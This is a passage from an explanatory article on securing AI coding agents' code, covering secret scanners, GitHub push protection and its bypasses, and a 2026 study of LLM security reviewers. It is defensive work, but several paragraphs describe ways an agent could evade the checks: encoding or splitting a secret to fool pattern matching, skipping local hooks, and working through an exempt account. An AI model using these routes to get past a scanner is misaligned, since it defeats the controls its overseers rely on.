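The agent's commits stay on its machine until they are pushed to the shared repository. A team can run a secret scanner before the commit, before GitHub accepts the push, or both.

Secret scanners mainly compare text with known patterns. A live Stripe key begins with `sk_live_` followed by a long string of letters and digits, so a scanner can recognise it with few false alarms. The password "autumn-invoices" has no such format. A broader rule could flag any text assigned to a variable with "password" in its name, but it would also flag test data and examples. A check for random-looking text would miss this password because it consists of ordinary words.

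Changing how the code stores a secret can also defeat pattern matching. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose developer had written a secret in Base64, which anyone can decode. An agent that needs to get past a scanner could do the same, or split the secret in two and join the pieces when the program runs.

A secret scanner can't find the refund page's missing access check, which would be just as dangerous if the key were stored in a vault. Flaws of this kind are common in agents' code. Help Net Security reports that the DryRun Security study found broken access control in both applications built by each of the three agents. The agents wrote code to check logins on ordinary web requests but didn't use it for the game's live connections.

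Scanning before the commit keeps the key out of the history. But the scanner works only on machines where someone has installed it, and Git has an option that skips such checks. GitHub's push protection runs on GitHub's own servers, so an agent can't avoid it by changing local settings. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, it checks each push for supported types of secret and for any patterns an organisation has added. If it blocks the push, the agent has to remove the key from the earlier commit as well as from the current file.

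The shop may have to turn this protection on, and if its repository is private, it could have none until then. *Push protection*, a guide to the feature, explains that GitHub protects users by default when they push to public repositories, but protection for the repository itself is off until an administrator enables it.

A contributor can sometimes bypass the block by giving a reason. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* lists false alarms and secrets that have already leaked among the valid reasons, though the owner must still replace any real secret. GitHub's *Delegated bypass for push protection* describes how an organisation can reserve bypasses for chosen people, who review everyone else's requests. The organisation can also exempt trusted automated accounts from scanning. GitHub intends this for programs such as migration bots, but a coding agent working through an exempt account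 would skip the check too.

The number of leaks that push protection prevents is hard to measure. A count of blocked pushes would include harmless test data and leave out every secret the scanner doesn't recognise. Push protection also can't prevent leaks when it is switched off, as the CISA contractor's leak shows.

Removing a leaked key from the repository does little to protect it. Chen and colleagues found that secrets deleted from 107 repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. Owners have to cancel the key and issue a new one, but many don't. GitGuardian retested secrets that were valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

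### Review before merging

Another model can review the change before it is merged into the main version of the project. Unlike a secret scanner, the model can read the surrounding code and work out that a refund needs an administrator's permission. But if it reviews the change on GitHub, the code has already been pushed, so the shop must still replace any key the model finds.

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) asked three models to each review 40 pull requests that had introduced vulnerabilities into Airbnb's software. They didn't tell the models that anything was wrong. GPT-5.5 found 52.5% of the vulnerabilities, Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5% and Opus 4.7 found 17.5%.

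These vulnerabilities had all got past the company's existing checks, so they may have been harder to find than average. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each review had found the problem, which might have favored its own reviews. With only 40 cases, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance.

The models often failed because they didn't investigate. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any file beyond the change itself. This happened mostly with small changes, such as one altered parameter, which can silently remove an access rule. In another case, Sonnet 4.6 noticed code that bypassed an access check but described it only as unusual, while GPT-5.5 recognised that a stranger could use it to perform a privileged operation.

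A reviewer can also reject a change for the wrong reason, as *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out. A model might reject the refund page because of the payment key without mentioning the missing access check. The agent would then move the key, and the next review might approve a page that still lets anyone order refunds.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent may have the same blind spots, and suggests using several independent reviewers. That should catch more vulnerabilities, but if any one reviewer can block a change, it will also produce more false alarms.

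Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri didn't measure false alarms, although their prompt told the models to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a doubtful one. The false alarm rate matters because most changes contain no vulnerability. Suppose that 50 of a team's 1,000 changes are vulnerable, and that a reviewer catches 52.5% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would raise about 26 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 78% of its alarms would be false. At 15 minutes per alarm, a person would need about 30 hours to check them all. To bring the share of false alarms down to 20%, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 of the secure changes.

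People are already struggling to keep up with agents' code. Guo and colleagues cite figures showing that agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% by September. In popular repositories, 58.2% of agents' pull requests received no explicit review. If secure defaults and brokers remove the routine problems first, human reviewers can spend their limited time on questions such as who may order a refund.
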